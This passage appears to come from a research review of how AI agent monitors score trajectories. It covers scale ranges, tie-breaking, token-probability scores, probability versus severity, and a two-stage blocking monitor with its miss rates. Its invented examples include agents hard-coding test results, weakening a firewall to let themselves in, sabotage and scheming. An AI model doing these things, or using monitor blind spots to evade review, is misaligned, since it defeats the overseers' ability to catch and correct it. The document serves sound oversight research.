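Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested numerical scales much more thoroughly, but for general judging rather than monitoring. Their main judge, GPT-5-mini, scored its own answers to questions in mathematics, science, coding, conversation and instruction following. They prompted it for a single number within a given range, with no explanation and no rubric, and varied only the range.

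They used thirteen ranges. Some were ordinary, such as 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 1,000, and others were deliberately odd, such as −3.7 to 8.9. They then converted all scores to a common scale from 0 to 100. These are some of the averages:

| Range given to the judge | Maths problems (MATH-500) | Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 86.5 | 97.4 | 83.2 |
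| 0 to 10 | 86.8 | 93.3 | 81.4 |
| 0 to 100 | 87.8 | 93.3 | 82.5 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 85.2 | 88.3 | 77.2 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 85.4 | 89.9 | 77.6 |

Individual scores changed more than the averages did. Across the twelve other ranges, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from the score on the 0-to-5 range, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Scores on tasks that left more to the judge's discretion changed more than scores on tasks with a checkable answer. Rating how suspiciously an agent behaved is presumably a task of the first kind.

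Much of the instability came from the judge's tendency to give certain numbers. On a range from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 58.5% of answers a 7.0, which converts to 80 on a 0-to-100 scale. It also gave most answers a 7 on a range from 6 to 7, where a 7 converts to 100. In mathematics, telling the judge to give fully correct answers the maximum score reduced the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points on the 6.2-to-7.2 range from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because "fully correct" has a less clear meaning for open-ended requests.

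These shifts matter to a company with a fixed threshold. If it changes its monitor's scale from 0–10 to 0–100 and its threshold from 7 to 70, it may well flag a different share of trajectories. It should set the new threshold using scores on trajectories known to be harmless.

The study provides much less evidence about detection, because Kim and colleagues report AUROC for each judge, from 0.696 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.934 for GPT-5.4, but not for each scale. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and on ties, so it doesn't fall if a judge gives 7.0 to everything it would otherwise have given 7.2. A judge whose scores change more with the range can still have a higher AUROC. Gemma-3-4B had an AUROC of 0.875, although 88% of its scores moved by more than 10 points between the ranges 0–5 and 0.74–1.48. Qwen3-8B had a lower AUROC, 0.841, although only 15.7% of its scores moved that much.

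Kim and colleagues also found that eight answer-writing models ranked in the same order by average score on all six scales they compared. This is reassuring for people who compare models, but a monitor has to rank individual trajectories. Many individual answers can change rank between scales even when averages over hundreds of answers stay in the same order.

Another general study, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), supports using a short scale. Six models and twelve graduate students rated the same 150 items on three scales, and the models agreed most closely with the students on the 0-to-5 scale and least closely on the 0-to-10 scale. Both groups could give fractional scores, so the difference doesn't come from the number of available values. The study measures whether the numbers match, as mean absolute error does, and a company can correct a mismatch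 by moving its monitor's threshold, so the result is not a good reason to abandon ten-point monitors.

### Ties at the top of the scale

A scale with more values helps only if it breaks ties near the threshold. Most of an AI company's trajectories are harmless and will tie at 1 or 2, but those ties don't matter because nobody would set a threshold there.

Suppose a company has 100,000 trajectories and can review 1,000 of them. Its monitor gives 400 trajectories a score of 10 and another 1,500 a score of 9. Flagging only the 10s leaves 600 reviews unused, while flagging the 9s as well produces 900 more flags than the company can review. To use all its reviews, it has to choose 600 of the 9s at random, even though some are probably much worse than others.

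In principle, a hundred-point scale would separate the nines. But if the monitor answers only in multiples of 5, they may become 90s and 95s. That still adds one useful threshold and requires no extra resources, so a company with this problem could try it, though Storf and colleagues' result suggests that the improvement would be small. An instruction to use the whole range, like the one in Aether's prompt, might help the monitor make finer distinctions.

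Apollo Research points out that averaging breaks ties more reliably because the mean can be a fraction. With three judges, the company could set its threshold at 9.33 or 9.67. Apollo doesn't separate this benefit from that of cancelling the judges' errors. Rounding the ensemble's averages to whole numbers and measuring detection again could separate the two. If most of the improvement disappeared, a single judge with a finer scoring scale might provide it for much less money.

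### Reading the score from token probabilities

There is a cheaper way to get a fine-grained score from one call. Before a language model writes its answer, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses these probabilities to turn a yes/no verdict into a continuous score:

score = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.30, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30) = 0.67. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the equivalent formula σ(log P(yes) − log P(no)), where σ is the logistic function. The ordinary yes/no verdict is this score thresholded at 0.5. It treats trajectories scoring 0.55 and 0.99 the same, which is why *Auditing the Judge* describes it as a one-bit version of the score and leaves it out of its main comparison.

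The same idea works for a ten-point scale. Instead of taking the most probable score, one multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds up the results:

expected score = Σ *s* × P(*s*)

Suppose a judge gives one trajectory an 8 with probability 0.6, a 9 with 0.3 and a 7 with 0.1, and gives another an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with 0.4. The most probable score is 8 in both cases, but the expected scores are 8.2 and 6.8. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues for expected scores for this reason. Expected scores still lose some information, since a judge that puts all its probability on 5 produces the same expected score as one that splits it equally between 1 and 9.

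If a judge answers immediately, repeated yes/no answers estimate P(yes), so reading P(yes) directly should take less compute and be more precise than collecting five votes. If a judge reasons first, its reasoning has usually reached a conclusion before it answers, and the token probabilities reflect only its confidence given that reasoning. Another run might reason differently and produce a confident answer in the other direction. Averaging several runs captures this uncertainty, which the token probabilities from one run miss. This is a serious limitation of using token probabilities for monitoring, because Apollo found that judges scored severity much better when they reasoned first.

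The extra decimal places can also be noise. In one example from *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), five identical queries about a research paper all produced a visible score of 3, but the expected scores were 3.10, 3.18, 3.08, 3.18 and 3.08. A threshold between 3.08 and 3.18 would therefore have classified identical inputs differently.

Reading a score from token probabilities can be difficult in practice. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) reports that the score token can be hard to find after written reasoning, because a phrase such as "Step 2" also contains a digit. Its solution was to search for a fixed label that precedes the score. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so any score outside that list needed an assumed probability. Scores above 9 can also cause problems because a model may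 write them as more than one token.

None of these papers studies agent monitoring, so the size of the benefit there is unknown. Adding token probabilities to Storf and colleagues' test would be an easy way to measure it. If Gemini's yes/no answers scored close to 0.9 with their probabilities included, the plain verdict would have done worse because it discarded information, not because of the question itself.

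### A probability and a severity are different scores

A higher score can mean that sabotage is more likely or that the harm is more severe. A score of 5 out of 10 could therefore mean an even chance of serious sabotage, or certainty that the agent did something moderately harmful. Researchers use both kinds of score. METR's monitors estimated the probability that the agent was pursuing a side task, and Quan and colleagues asked for a probability of reward hacking. Apollo Research asks how severe the harm is. Storf and colleagues ask for a degree of suspicion, which is closer to a probability.

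The two can rank trajectories in opposite orders. In these invented cases, the first number is the chance that the misconduct happened and the second is its severity if it did:

| Trajectory | Probability | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Agent commits a test key to a private repository | 99% | 2 |
| Agent hard-codes an invoice total to pass a test | 95% | 4 |
| Agent weakens a firewall rule, perhaps to let itself in later | 15% | 9 |

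A company that flags everything above 50% would review the first two cases and miss the firewall case. A company that flags a severity of 7 or more would review only the firewall case, if its judge scores what might have happened. A judge that scores only what is certain might give that case a 3.

Multiplying the columns doesn't solve this, because severity points are not amounts of harm. The test key gets 1.98 and the firewall 1.35. On Apollo's scale, a 10 is a catastrophe that an organisation can't reverse, which is far more than five times as bad as a 2. If the company estimates that a severity of 2 costs it $100 and a severity of 9 costs $1 million, the expected losses are $99 for the test key and $150,000 for the firewall, which clearly puts the firewall case first. Even rough estimates like these put the cases in a sensible order.

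The difference also matters for ensembles. If one judge thinks sabotage is 10% likely and another thinks it is 90% likely, an average of 50% is a reasonable summary. But if one gives a severity of 1 because it saw no sabotage and the other gives a 9 because it did, the average of 5 indicates a moderate harm that neither judge reported. A monitor could return both a probability and a severity with a few extra output tokens, and the company could then combine them itself.

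Apollo gives three reasons for using severity scores instead of binary detection. It grades whole trajectories in large batches after the agent has finished, and a graded score helps users find the most interesting failures. Users can also set their own threshold instead of accepting the developer's. Finally, graded scores should be better targets for fine-tuning, since a model can learn about borderline cases from them and doesn't need retraining when the threshold changes.

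The first two reasons are convincing, but they support any graded score, including a probability. The third has some indirect support from the Kimi pilot, where the monitor gave few other scores after training on only 1s and 10s at a high learning rate. Apollo did no fine-tuning in that study and had yet to publish its results for binary detection, so it had not compared the two formats itself. The best argument for scoring severity is that Apollo's judges look for visible damage. The trajectory usually makes clear whether an agent committed a key, and a reviewer needs to know how much it matters. For sandbagging or scheming, the uncertainty is mostly about what the agent was trying to do, so a probability seems more useful.

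### When the monitor has to block an action

An agent waiting for permission to run a command needs a yes or no, so a ranking is no use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that approves or blocks the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, before they happen. The monitor runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning, the agent's own messages or the tools' outputs.

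The monitor is first instructed to err on the side of blocking and answers yes or no in one token. If the answer is yes, it reads the same input again and reasons before deciding. Only the final instruction changes, so nearly all of the input for the second reading comes from the cache at a lower price.

| | First answer only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
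| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

These verdicts are much better than Gemini's appeared to be. If the harmless calls and the overeager actions came from one dataset, the formula above would give a partial AUROC of 0.74 for the first answer and 0.84 for both stages. These figures aren't comparable with Storf and colleagues', because Anthropic's monitor judges single actions and its harmless and overeager examples come from different sources. They do show that a yes/no monitor can work well when someone has chosen its boundary deliberately. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

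A yes/no verdict suits this job because the software must either run the command or stop it, and no reviewer will sort the results later. False alarms also do little harm here. When Anthropic's monitor blocks a harmless action, the agent usually finds another way to proceed, and a person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A score is more useful to a company that reviews trajectories afterwards.

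A blocking monitor that answers yes or no can also produce a score, because its answer comes with token probabilities. A developer with access to these probabilities could make the first stage stricter or more lenient by moving a threshold, without rewriting the instruction and testing it again from scratch.
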